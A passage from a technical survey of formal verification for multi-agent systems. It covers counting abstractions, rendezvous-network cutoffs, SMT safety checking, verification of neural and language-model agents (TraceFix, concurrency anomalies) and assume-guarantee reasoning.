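Counting saves less as the agents become more different. Suppose fifty of the hundred agents are writers and fifty are reviewers, and each agent has five local states. The checker then needs separate counts for the two roles, and the number of configurations rises from 4.6 million to about 10¹¹. If every agent has its own role, every count is 0 or 1 and the number of configurations is again 5¹⁰⁰.

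A long memory has a similar effect on identical agents. Treating a hundred agents as interchangeable reduces the number of joint states by at most a factor of 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸. That reduction is enough when each agent has five local states. If a long memory gives each agent a million local states, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ joint states, and about 10⁴⁴² configurations remain after the reduction.

Counts of the agents in each state can also omit information that determines the outcome. Suppose one of four agents is working and each of the other three is waiting for a reply from a particular agent. If agent 1 waits for agent 2, agent 2 for agent 3, and agent 3 for the working agent, all of them may finish. If agent 3 waits for agent 1 instead, those three are stuck forever. The counts are the same in both cases, with one agent working and three waiting. A checker can add each agent's partner to its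 local state, but then the number of local states grows with the group. If a rule concerns only one or two named agents, the checker can track those exactly and count the rest, provided that the others do not remember identities.

### Agents that meet in pairs

In a *rendezvous network*, identical agents meet two at a time, and both may change state. Any two agents in suitable states can meet, so the number of agents in each state describes the system exactly. Such networks can model molecules in a solution and some multithreaded programs. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study whether there is a number B such that every group of at least B agents *can* bring all its members from a start state to a final state. They call B a cutoff, although it concerns what some run achieves, not what all runs satisfy. If the final state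 is a failure, the existence of a cutoff means that in every large enough group, all the agents can fail.

Suppose the only possible meeting is between two agents in the start state, and both then finish. Then only groups with an even number of agents can finish, so there is no cutoff. If an agent in the start state can also finish by meeting one that has already finished, every group of two or more can finish.

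For networks of this kind, Horn and Sangnier proved that a cutoff exists exactly when two consecutive sizes, n and n + 1, both succeed. A larger group can split into subgroups of these sizes that finish separately. Subgroups of three and four, for example, can add up to any total from six upwards. In general, any group of n² or more can be split this way.

Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) showed in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy* that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a cutoff exists. By contrast, checking a single network of a given size is PSPACE-complete for most properties. Horn and Sangnier explain that the unbounded question can be easier because an algorithm can add as many agents as it needs to make a plan work.

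The polynomial-time algorithm relies on two simplified versions of the problem, one that allows fractions of a meeting and one that allows only whole numbers of meetings, including negative ones. In the example with one kind of meeting, each meeting moves two agents to the final state, so half a meeting moves one. No whole number of meetings does, which is why there is no cutoff. The extra kind of meeting moves exactly one agent, so whole numbers are then enough. When both versions have suitable solutions and the group is large enough, the fractional solution can be scaled up to whole numbers, and the whole-number solution deals with the remainder. A negative number in that solution means leaving out some of the many meetings in the scaled solution. The cutoff is at most exponential in the size of the protocol.

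Small changes can make these problems far harder. If the network has a leader, meaning one agent with its own program (such as the lock manager in the file example), the cutoff question is still decidable but non-elementary. The leader can direct the other agents one at a time, using them as tokens in a Petri net, a model of systems with unbounded counters whose reachability problem is non-elementary. The splitting argument also fails, because only one subgroup can have the leader. Rewording the property can also make the problem harder. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that deciding whether some group can put *at least* one agent in a given state takes polynomial time, but the same question for *exactly* one agent is non-elementary.

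### Searching backwards with an SMT solver

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a method for checking safety for any number of agents without a cutoff. The method uses an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to formulas about other kinds of data, such as numbers and arrays. It stores the agents' local variables in arrays of unspecified length, with one entry per agent. It starts from a formula for the bad states, such as "some robot is at the target", and computes a formula for the states that can lead there in one step, then in two, and so on. If an initial state satisfies one of these formulas, the system is unsafe. If a step adds no new states before this happens, the system is safe for every number of agents.

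When any selection of agents may act at each step, both answers are correct and the search finds every violation. The search might still run forever on a safe system, but Felli and colleagues prove that it always stops if no condition in the program or the rule compares the variables of two different agents. For example, a condition can be "agent 1 and agent 2 are both at waypoint B" but not "agent 1 is wherever agent 2 is heading".

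If instead every agent that can act must do so, a "safe" answer is still correct, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. The formulas then have to describe all agents at once, and the solver's method can fail to account for some of them.

In the main test, an unlimited number of robots try to reach a target defended by a cannon, with the two sides taking turns. Each robot must pass through waypoint A or B, and snow may block any of the paths. The cannon can aim a pulse at one waypoint, which stops robots from entering it, and can fire a blast at a waypoint, which destroys at least one robot there. The tool checks whether the robots are always kept from the target, whichever allowed actions the cannon takes. It found a violation in 2.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop. In this violation, the cannon aims its pulse at B, the robots go to A, the cannon switches the pulse to A, and the robots move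 on to the target.

That run depends on the cannon never firing. A better plan keeps the pulse on A and fires at B whenever robots arrive there. This stops a single robot, but two robots that reach B together can still win, because a blast may destroy only one of them. If the model instead forces every agent to act whenever it can, one blast destroys every robot at the waypoint, because being destroyed counts as an action in this system. The plan is then safe against any number of robots. Whether the plan is safe therefore depends on a modelling convention that is easy to overlook.

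### From what size does a property hold?

Swarm designers often want a property that small groups lack. For example, one robot cannot search a large building in ten minutes, but fifty might. Checking whether such a property holds for every number of agents is pointless, because small groups fail it. *Emergence identification* means finding a threshold such that the property holds for every group with at least that many agents.

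Suppose each robot independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a survivor within the time limit. The chance that at least one of n robots succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 99 per cent at n = 44 and keeps rising. Real robots get in each other's way, so a team of 60 may fall short of 99 per cent even if a team of 44 exceeds it, and a verifier has to prove that the property holds for every larger team. If a cutoff argument shows that the answer stops changing at some size c, the verifier need only check sizes up to c. If the property holds at c, the threshold is one more than the largest size that fails.

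Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, gave a sound and complete procedure for deciding whether a swarm has an emergent property. They applied it to the beta algorithm, in which a robot that loses contact with a neighbour turns back if too few of its other neighbours can still reach the lost one. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, did the same for time-limited properties of swarms with random behaviour, and tested their method on an algorithm that covers an area the way ants do.

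A threshold calculated assuming every robot works may be too low when some break down. Kouvaros describes a related method that computes the largest ratio of faulty to working agents at which a swarm of any size still meets its specification. Like the cutoff results for identical agents, the method relies on a finite model of each robot's behaviour, which is hard to provide when the robot perceives its surroundings through a neural network.

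## Agents driven by neural networks and language models

The agents in the earlier examples follow rules that a verifier can read. A neural network instead computes its actions by arithmetic on numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read a rule off those numbers. A network is still a mathematical function, so researchers can prove facts about it directly, and they have done so for small networks over short runs. Language models are far too large for these methods, and the proofs that involve them concern the software around the model.

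### Checking one decision

A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in most verification research, applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to the sum. A typical input-output property is that a collision-avoidance network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input violates such a property is NP-complete.

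The certificate for a violation lists which units are on, meaning they receive a positive sum, and which are off. With these states fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input in polynomial time if one exists.

For the hardness half, one can build a network that checks whether an assignment makes a Boolean formula true. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a condition that it equal zero forces x to be a truth value. "Not x" is then 1 − x, and

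1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With a few such units per clause, the network has an input that produces the right outputs exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

### Translation to mixed-integer programs

Practical tools hand the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. Such a program is a list of linear inequalities in which some variables can be any real number and others must be whole numbers. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use a standard translation of y = ReLU(x). If x always lies between −3 and 5, the inequalities are

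y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 5d, y ≤ x + 3(1 − d)

where d is 0 or 1. If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x, and the first requires x to be at least 0. If d = 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires x to be at most 0. So d records whether the unit is on.

The list of such inequalities for the whole network grows in proportion to the network's size. The verifier adds an inequality that holds only when the output breaks the rule. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the inequalities, those values include an input that violates the rule. If no such values exist, the rule holds. A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. A good solver rules out most of them without trying each one, but in the worst case it cannot.

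### A network in a loop with its environment

Each action an agent takes changes the environment, and the new state becomes the agent's next input. Akintunde and colleagues model one network interacting with an environment that may respond to an action in several ways. The states contain real numbers, so there are infinitely many. No algorithm can decide in general whether every run eventually reaches a given kind of state, even if the environment can respond to each action in only one way.

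In the proof, the system simulates a Turing machine. The environment's state encodes the tape to the left of the head as one real number and the tape to the right as another, and each step of the loop computes the machine's next configuration. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, point out that the proof of a 2022 version of this theorem is faulty because it builds a discontinuous function from ReLU units, which can only produce continuous functions.

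An encoding that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in 1995 avoids the jump. It writes the tape as a number x in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the first symbol is 0, x lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 1, x lies between ¾ and 1. No tape corresponds to a number between ½ and ¾, so a continuous function has room to change there. The first symbol is

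b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

and 4x − 2b − 1 is the number for the rest of the tape. Hosseini and colleagues rely on related work to prove undecidability for agents with memory.

These proofs need numbers with unlimited digits. A network that stores 64 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states, so an algorithm could in principle search them all. In practice there are too many to search, so researchers limit the number of steps instead.

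Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded branching-time logic. Its formulas can require that a condition hold after k steps on every path, or on some path, and can nest such requirements. Checking whether a system satisfies a formula is in coNEXPTIME, which means that every violation has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. If the environment can respond in two ways at each step, there are 2ᵏ paths, and the certificate is a solution to a mixed-integer program that covers all of them. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because a formula can alternate between "some next state" and "every next state" and so express a game in which two players take turns setting Boolean variables.

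### Agents with memory

A feed-forward network reacts only to its current input. A recurrent network also passes some numbers to itself from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. Hosseini and colleagues verify systems of several such agents that only partly observe their environment. They show that properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable and combine two methods to check them.

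The cheaper method, bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. One of their examples is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a single memory value z that starts at 0. At each step, the new value of z is

ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

Bound propagation treats the two inner terms as unrelated. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the method's upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step. The method can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact z stays at 0, because the second term is never smaller than the first.

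A mixed-integer program keeps track of such connections but takes longer to solve. The intervals make it easier to solve by establishing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is always on and needs no 0-or-1 variable.

Some properties without a time limit can also be verified. To prove that something bad never happens, it is enough to find an *inductive invariant*, a set of safe joint states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves. The general problem is undecidable, so the search for an invariant may end without an answer.

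Hosseini and colleagues tried this on networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays up for ever, for each of four limits on its angle. For a network with the same total of 32 units in a single layer, two of the four checks ran out of time at 10,000 seconds. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

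The largest network controlled a simulated lunar lander and had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Checking a limit on the lander's tilt after ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for an earlier exact method. The simulator normally runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight.

In the multi-agent test, two or four agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent was controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of eight units. The tool checked, over up to nine steps, whether one agent reaches a landmark and stays there. The time this took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

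### Any number of neural agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to *neural-symbolic* agents, in which a neural network interprets what the agent observes and an ordinary program chooses the action. All the agents are identical, and each can see which actions occurred in a round but not how many agents performed them.

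The method keeps the m agents that the rule mentions and replaces all the others with a single abstract agent, which records which local states at least one of the replaced agents occupies. Checking this abstract system and the system with only the m agents is enough to prove a rule about every run up to a fixed number of steps.

Counting agents only as "none", "one" or "many" causes no false alarms here, although it can in other cases. Because the agents cannot count one another and the rule covers only a fixed number of steps, a large enough real group can reproduce anything the abstract system does within those steps.

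The test was a game in which a colony needs a guard. Every agent starts with 3 units of health and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 units when it guards and regains 1 when it rests, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

The tool showed that both agents in a colony of two can survive two rounds but not three. In any colony of three or more, two agents can survive for three, four or five rounds. This is because two agents who alternate each lose 2 and regain 1 every two rounds, while three who take turns break even. The tool also showed that survival is never guaranteed, because the volunteers may all decide to rest.

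The network had only two hidden layers of four units, but checking three agents for five rounds took 133 seconds, and with six agents the tool had not finished checking four rounds after an hour. Using small cases to cover systems of every size avoids those larger checks, but the abstract agent also takes a lot of computation. Some of the checks that included it ran out of time, two of them at only three rounds.

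### Language models as unrestricted components

No comparable proof seems to exist for a language model. The networks above have at most 64 recurrent units, while a language model has billions of weights. Its layers also multiply inputs together and use exponentials, which linear inequalities can only approximate. The required behaviour is also harder to specify. A limit on a lander's tilt can be written as an inequality, but nobody has a formula for whether a reply misleads the reader.

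Verifiers usually do not analyse the network itself and instead treat the language model as a component that may choose any option the surrounding software allows. They then prove that the system obeys the rule whatever the component chooses. This over-approximates the real system's behaviour, so a safety proof also applies to the real system. The proof holds for any model, including later replacements, and for any prompt, including one written by an attacker.

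This approach also removes the model's memory from the joint state. There are more possible conversations of a few thousand words than any checker could cover. If the model is treated as free to take any allowed action after any conversation, the checker does not need to track which conversation took place. The remaining joint states describe the protocol, and their number still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

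Suppose the coding agents are language models and can reach the two files only through the lock manager. The rule against simultaneous editing then holds whatever the models do, but they can still deadlock. The designers can prevent this by making the lock manager refuse B to any agent that does not hold A. But a model could still take A and never do anything else, leaving all the others waiting. Proving a liveness property therefore requires an assumption about what the models eventually do, which a safety property can hold without.

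Such a proof leaves out a good deal:

- The checker sees the label of a message, not its content. It can establish that no code ships without an "approved" message, but not that the reviewer read the code. Two agents could also use the text of permitted messages to agree on something harmful.
- The proof says nothing about actions outside the protocol. An agent with access to a command line might write to a file without asking for the lock.
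- There are no probabilities. A failure that requires a bizarre choice by the model counts just as much as one that would happen every day.

### TraceFix: from task description to verified protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use this approach to design protocols for groups of language-model agents. The model checker is TLC, which works on TLA+, a language that Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems as states and transitions. The protocols are in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+. The pipeline has five steps:

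1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task. It lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels between agents, with the message labels that each channel may carry.
2. It writes a PlusCal program for each agent. Where an agent has to use its judgement, the program offers a choice, such as "either approve or ask for a revision".
3. TLC explores every order of steps and every choice, with a limit on the number of unread messages per channel, normally three. A run that exceeds the limit counts as a violation.
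4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the run that led to it and edits the programs, and TLC checks them again.
5. The verified programs go word for word into the agents' prompts. When the system runs, a monitor rejects any lock or message operation that is not on the list from the first step.

TLC checks the same requirements for every task. The agents must not deadlock, two agents must never hold the same lock, and when the agents finish, they must not leave locks held or messages unread. The requirements do not include liveness, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting work forever.

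In one task, seven agents (four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor) produce a long survey article, with six locks and 17 channels. In Claude's initial protocol, the analyst prepared figures for each researcher once and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step run ending in deadlock, in which the reviewer asks the fourth researcher for a revision and the researcher sends new data to the analyst, who has already stopped. The researcher then waits for the figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

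Claude changed the program so that the analyst keeps serving requests until every researcher has finished. A second repair fixed a similar mistake in the reviewer's program, which had counted approvals and stopped too early. TLC then explored all 7.7 million joint states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues ran the pipeline on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Each final check took less than a minute. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt because Claude had the agents take locks in alphabetical order, the "lock A first" solution from the two-file example. The mistakes arose when messages interacted with retries and revisions.

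### What happens when the agents run

To test whether verified protocols help in practice, Xia and colleagues ran all the tasks in simulation with two small models, sometimes with injected faults. They compared four set-ups. The first used the verified protocol and the monitor. The second gave agents the same prompts and tools, but the monitor did not check operations against the protocol. In the third, a mediator program carried out every lock and message operation for the agents. In the fourth, the agents had only a shared chat room. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per set-up. Livelock means that agents keep acting without making progress.

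| Set-up | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Lock violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 0 |
| Same prompts, no protocol check | 69.7% | 21.1% | 8 |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% | 879 |

TLC had proved the protocols free of deadlock, yet 8.8 per cent of the monitored runs got stuck. The proof assumes that each agent follows its program step by step, but the monitor checks only whether an operation is on the list, not whether it comes at the right point. An agent that skips a step or takes its locks in the wrong order can therefore cause a deadlock that the protocol excludes. The locks themselves enforce mutual exclusion, even if the agents don't cooperate, and none of the monitored runs violated it.

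The mediator enforced more and got stuck less often, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and fewer than half of its runs met every objective. Dantas and colleagues report a more extreme case. A filter blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

In a separate comparison, Xia and colleagues measured the effect of verification itself by running 15 tasks with both a verified protocol and a version that had failed verification, using the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock ended 14.1 per cent of runs with the verified protocols and 31.1 per cent with the others.

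In one of the failed versions, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, while a test runner held the build server and waited for the repository. This is the same kind of deadlock as in the two-file example. It did not occur in any of nine test runs, so testing alone could easily have missed it. With two injected faults, however, the failed version met only 71 per cent of its objectives, while the repaired version met them all.

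Enforcement mattered more for the weaker of the two models, gpt-5-nano. With the switch to this model, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated set-ups and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve, today's much stronger models would gain less from enforcement than these two did.

The proofs also depend on the limits set for TLC. Five of the repair attempts followed a timeout, and these allowed fewer unread messages or simplified how agents retry. Xia and colleagues tested whether the usual limit of three messages hides errors by raising it to five and seven on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four still passed. The fifth timed out after five minutes even with a limit of three, so its successful check presumably relies on a lower limit or a simpler model.

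### Acting on outdated data

Each step of a PlusCal program happens all at once, but a real language model may spend seconds or minutes on an answer, and the data it read may change in the meantime. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a travel-booking system. One agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight reservation. While it is writing, the traveller uses another agent to change the date to 21 June. The flight agent then books the flight for 14 June, which is now the wrong date, even though no component has malfunctioned.

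Khan's model divides every operation into reading, generating and writing. The flight booking is an instance of *stale generation*, in which an agent acts on a value that changed after it was read. Three other errors have formal definitions in TLA+:

- An agent plans to use a tool that has since disappeared from the list of available tools.
- An agent builds on another agent's work, which that agent then withdraws.
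- External effects, such as emails or payments, happen in a different order from the decisions behind them.

All of these closely resemble ones studied in database theory. Here, however, the data stay exposed for as long as the model is generating, and nobody can undo an email once an agent has sent it.

TLC produced an example of each error with two agents, at most two shared values and at most four operations. For the positive results, Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Each error has a detector, a program that reads the log of operations, and the proofs show that the detector reports an error exactly when the log contains one according to the definition. Unlike TLC's searches, these proofs are not restricted to small examples. Verus checked all 274 proof obligations. The proofs rely on two basic axioms and on the assumption that the operating system's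 locks work correctly.

Khan also verified ways to prevent stale generation. One locks the data from the moment an agent reads them until it writes. Another lets agents work without locks, but checks whether anything an agent read has changed before accepting its result. If so, the agent has to start again. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before acceptance used about 8 per cent more tokens on one workload and had no clear effect on the others.

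A common shortcut is to skip this check for operations that write nothing to shared memory. The guarantee then holds only if every operation writes to shared memory, and on one workload 3 per cent of cases went undetected.

To handle withdrawn work, a separate program records which results depend on each plan and discards those results when the plan is withdrawn. In live tests with three families of models, the program prevented the error in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan. Khan tested the remedies for the other two errors only on artificial schedules, without language models.

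These errors also occur in published software. Khan reproduced a lost update, in which one agent's change silently overwrites another's, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. The overall frequency of these errors is unknown. Stale generation appeared in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce those results.

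The detectors assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, as in systems that replay recorded runs. If the output is partly random, the log is not enough to tell whether an outdated value changed what the agent did. The proofs also do not address whether the data is correct. If the traveller had entered the wrong date to begin with, the detectors would report nothing.

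### Translating requirements into formulas

TraceFix and Khan's detectors are unusual in treating agents as separate processes that run at the same time. The review by Dantas and colleagues includes two studies that verify multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single thread of control. One builds a single automaton for the whole plan to check how a language model divides tasks among robots. The other models the system as one finite-state machine, with the language model as an unrestricted component. With one thread, no agent can change a value while another is still processing, so errors like the wrong flight date cannot appear. Neither study examines what a coalition of agents could bring about.

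Dantas and colleagues consider the main bottleneck to be an earlier step, the translation of requirements from ordinary language into formal language. A mistake there can be hard to spot. Take the requirement that every request eventually gets a reply. With → for "if … then", the correct formula is

G (request → F reply)

Moving one bracket gives

(G request) → F reply

which means that if there is a request at every single moment, there will be a reply at some point. A system that never replies satisfies this formula as long as there is at least one moment without a request. A model checker would correctly report that the formula holds, and the engineers would draw the wrong conclusion.

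Language models often write formulas that are grammatically valid but do not express the intended meaning. On a benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 per cent described the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. For temporal logic, one study reports accuracy between 44 and 86 per cent, depending on how much the user helps to resolve ambiguities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better.

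The review gives its lowest certainty rating to the planning figures and also to six of its nine main claims, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. When three of its authors screened the results of a repeated search, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed.

TraceFix avoids part of the translation problem because its requirements are the same for every task, so nobody has to write new ones. But the PlusCal programs are also translated from a task description, and TLC cannot check whether they match the task the user had in mind. Xia and colleagues found that this matters most after timeouts. When a repair simplified the retries so that the check would finish, the proof was valid for the simplified protocol, but that protocol no longer covered everything the original task required.

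## Assume-guarantee reasoning: proving the whole from its parts

Proofs about language-model agents often need an assumption about what the models do, for example that an agent holding a lock eventually releases it. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such assumptions explicit. It examines one component (an agent or the environment) at a time and proves what that component guarantees if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. When the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions made for the others, facts about the whole group follow without a search through its joint states.

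The method dates from the early 1980s. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) described each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions. Cliff Jones developed a similar method in 1983 for programs that interfere with one another. Pnueli (1985) brought the idea into temporal logic in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*. Theorists are still extending the method. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops an algebra for combining components with such guarantees.

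### The triple and the basic rule

M₁ ‖ M₂ stands for the system in which two components run together, taking part jointly in the actions they share and separately in all others. An assume-guarantee triple has the form

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

and means that every system that contains component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. If the assumption is "true", M guarantees P in any surroundings.

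Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, review the simplest rule for proving a safety property P of two components. It has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

The conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩. The rule is sound because, by the second premise, every system containing M₂ satisfies A, including M₁ ‖ M₂. Since M₁ ‖ M₂ also contains M₁, it satisfies P by the first premise.

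A checker that uses the rule searches M₁ together with A for a violation of P, and then searches M₂ for any behaviour that A forbids. It never builds M₁ ‖ M₂, which can have a million states if M₁ and M₂ have 1,000 each. If A has ten states, each search covers at most 10,000 combinations, apart from a few extra states to keep track of P.

The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever P holds for the whole system, some assumption A makes both premises true. Choosing A = M₂ always works, but then the first search covers the entire system. The rule therefore saves work only if someone finds an assumption much smaller than M₂.

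### The file locks

In the file example, suppose that the lock manager records only whether each lock is free or taken. It marks a lock as taken when it grants it and as free when it receives a release message, without checking who sent the message. If agent 2 released a lock that agent 1 was holding, the manager could then give that lock to agent 3. Its guarantee therefore needs an assumption:

⟨agents release only locks they hold⟩ manager ⟨no agent gets a lock that another agent holds⟩

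To prove this, consider the first time the manager grants a lock, say A, that some agent already holds. Up to then that agent was the only holder, so by the assumption nobody has released A since that agent got it. The manager therefore still has A marked as taken. It never grants a lock marked as taken, so there can be no such first time.

The agents need no assumption:

⟨true⟩ agent ⟨it releases only locks it holds, and edits only while it holds both⟩

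Checking the agent's five local states confirms this. With the manager as M₁ and all the agents together as M₂, the basic rule shows that no lock ever has two holders. An agent holds lock A whenever it edits, so no two agents ever edit at the same time.

The argument does not depend on the number of agents. The manager has four states, since each of the two locks is either free or taken, and all the agents run the same five-state program. The checks cover nine states in total, whereas the full system has 283 billion reachable joint states with thirty agents and about 3.3 × 10³³ with a hundred. If thirty agents ran thirty different five-state programs, the checks would cover 154 states, because the sizes of the parts are added rather than multiplied.

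The division also helps when something goes wrong. If one agent's program sometimes releases a lock that it does not hold, only that agent's check fails, and the engineers know where to look. (These guarantees do not rule out deadlock, which depends on the order in which agents take the locks.)

Multithreaded programs have the same structure. *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs* (Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer) describes a checker in which the programmer states what the other threads may do to shared data. The checker then treats each thread as an ordinary sequential program and does not have to consider every way the threads could interleave.

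### Circular assumptions

In the lock example the manager relies on the agents, but the agents rely on nobody. Often two components rely on each other. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the example of a fault-tolerant control system in which several computers keep their clocks synchronised. To do so, each computer must know which of the others are working, and to know that, it needs a synchronised clock. It is tempting to use a circular rule with the premises

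1. ⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩
2. ⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩

and conclude that M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies both P₁ and P₂.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a small example to show that this reasoning sometimes works and sometimes fails. Agent 1 controls a number c, and Agent 2 controls a number d. Both numbers start at 0. Agent 1 repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, while Agent 2 repeatedly sets d to the current value of c.

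Let P₁ be "c is always 0" and P₂ be "d is always 0". Each agent guarantees its property if the other does, and the conclusion is true because both numbers stay at 0.

Now let P₁ be "c eventually becomes 1 and stays 1", and let P₂ be the same for d. Both premises are again true, because if d settles at 1, agent 1 copies it and c settles at 1 too, and likewise the other way round. The circular rule then gives the false conclusion that both numbers reach 1, although neither ever changes.

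The difference is that "always 0" is a safety property, so a violation must happen at some first moment. Kenneth McMillan's version of the rule, which he published in 1999, makes use of this. It strengthens the premises so that each guarantee lasts one step longer than the assumption behind it:

1. If P₂ has held at every moment before t, then P₁ holds at t.
2. If P₁ has held at every moment before t, then P₂ holds at t.

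Here P₁ and P₂ are conditions on a single moment, such as "c is 0". The proof is by induction over time. At the first moment there is nothing earlier to check, so both conditions hold. If both have held at every moment before t, the premises show that both hold at t, so they hold at every moment. The clock example fits this pattern because synchronisation in one round depends on the membership list from the previous round, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that.

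The induction does not work for "c eventually becomes 1", because that property has no first moment of failure. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". For example, two agents that each promise to answer once the other has answered can both keep their promises by staying silent.

Rushby checked McMillan's rule with PVS, a program for writing and verifying formal proofs. The proof was a short induction, although other groups had apparently spent months on similar attempts without success. The rule is sound but incomplete, so it cannot verify some correct systems. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) study circular rules of this kind, and Rushby credits them with an extended version that is both sound and complete.

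Circular reasoning can also show when it is safe to act on old data. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two agents compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b. Whenever a is larger, agent 1 replaces a by a − b, and whenever b is larger, agent 2 replaces b by b − a. In a realistic program, agent 1 first copies b and subtracts the copy a moment later, when b might have changed, which is the same danger as in the flight booking for the wrong date. But agent 1 only needs b to stay the same while a is larger, and agent 2 changes b only while b is larger. Agent 2 relies on agent 1 in the same way. Each agent's assumption about the other is much simpler than the other's program.

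### Learning an assumption

For many years people had to write assumptions by hand, and Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that this limited the method's practical use. An algorithm can now often find them. It works towards the *weakest assumption*, which an environment E satisfies if and only if M₁ ‖ E satisfies P. For a safety property and a component with finitely many states, the weakest assumption always exists and is a finite automaton.

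The algorithm, L*, is Dana Angluin's general method for learning an unknown automaton by asking two kinds of questions. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a given sequence of actions. A conjecture proposes a complete automaton, and if it is wrong, the answer includes a sequence that the proposed automaton gets wrong. Here a model checker answers both kinds of question.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu illustrate the loop with a sender and a receiver. The sender repeats three actions: it takes an input (in), sends a message (send) and waits for an acknowledgement (ack). The receiver accepts the message (send), produces an output (out) and acknowledges (ack). The property P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. Taking the sender as M₁, the algorithm looks for an assumption about the receiver's three actions, as follows:

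1. L* asks about sequences of one action. The checker runs the sender on each to see whether P can fail. The sequence "out" is bad, because the output comes before any input. "Send" is fine. So is "ack", because the sender has not sent anything yet and cannot take part in an acknowledgement.
2. L* makes its first conjecture, a one-state automaton that allows everything except out.
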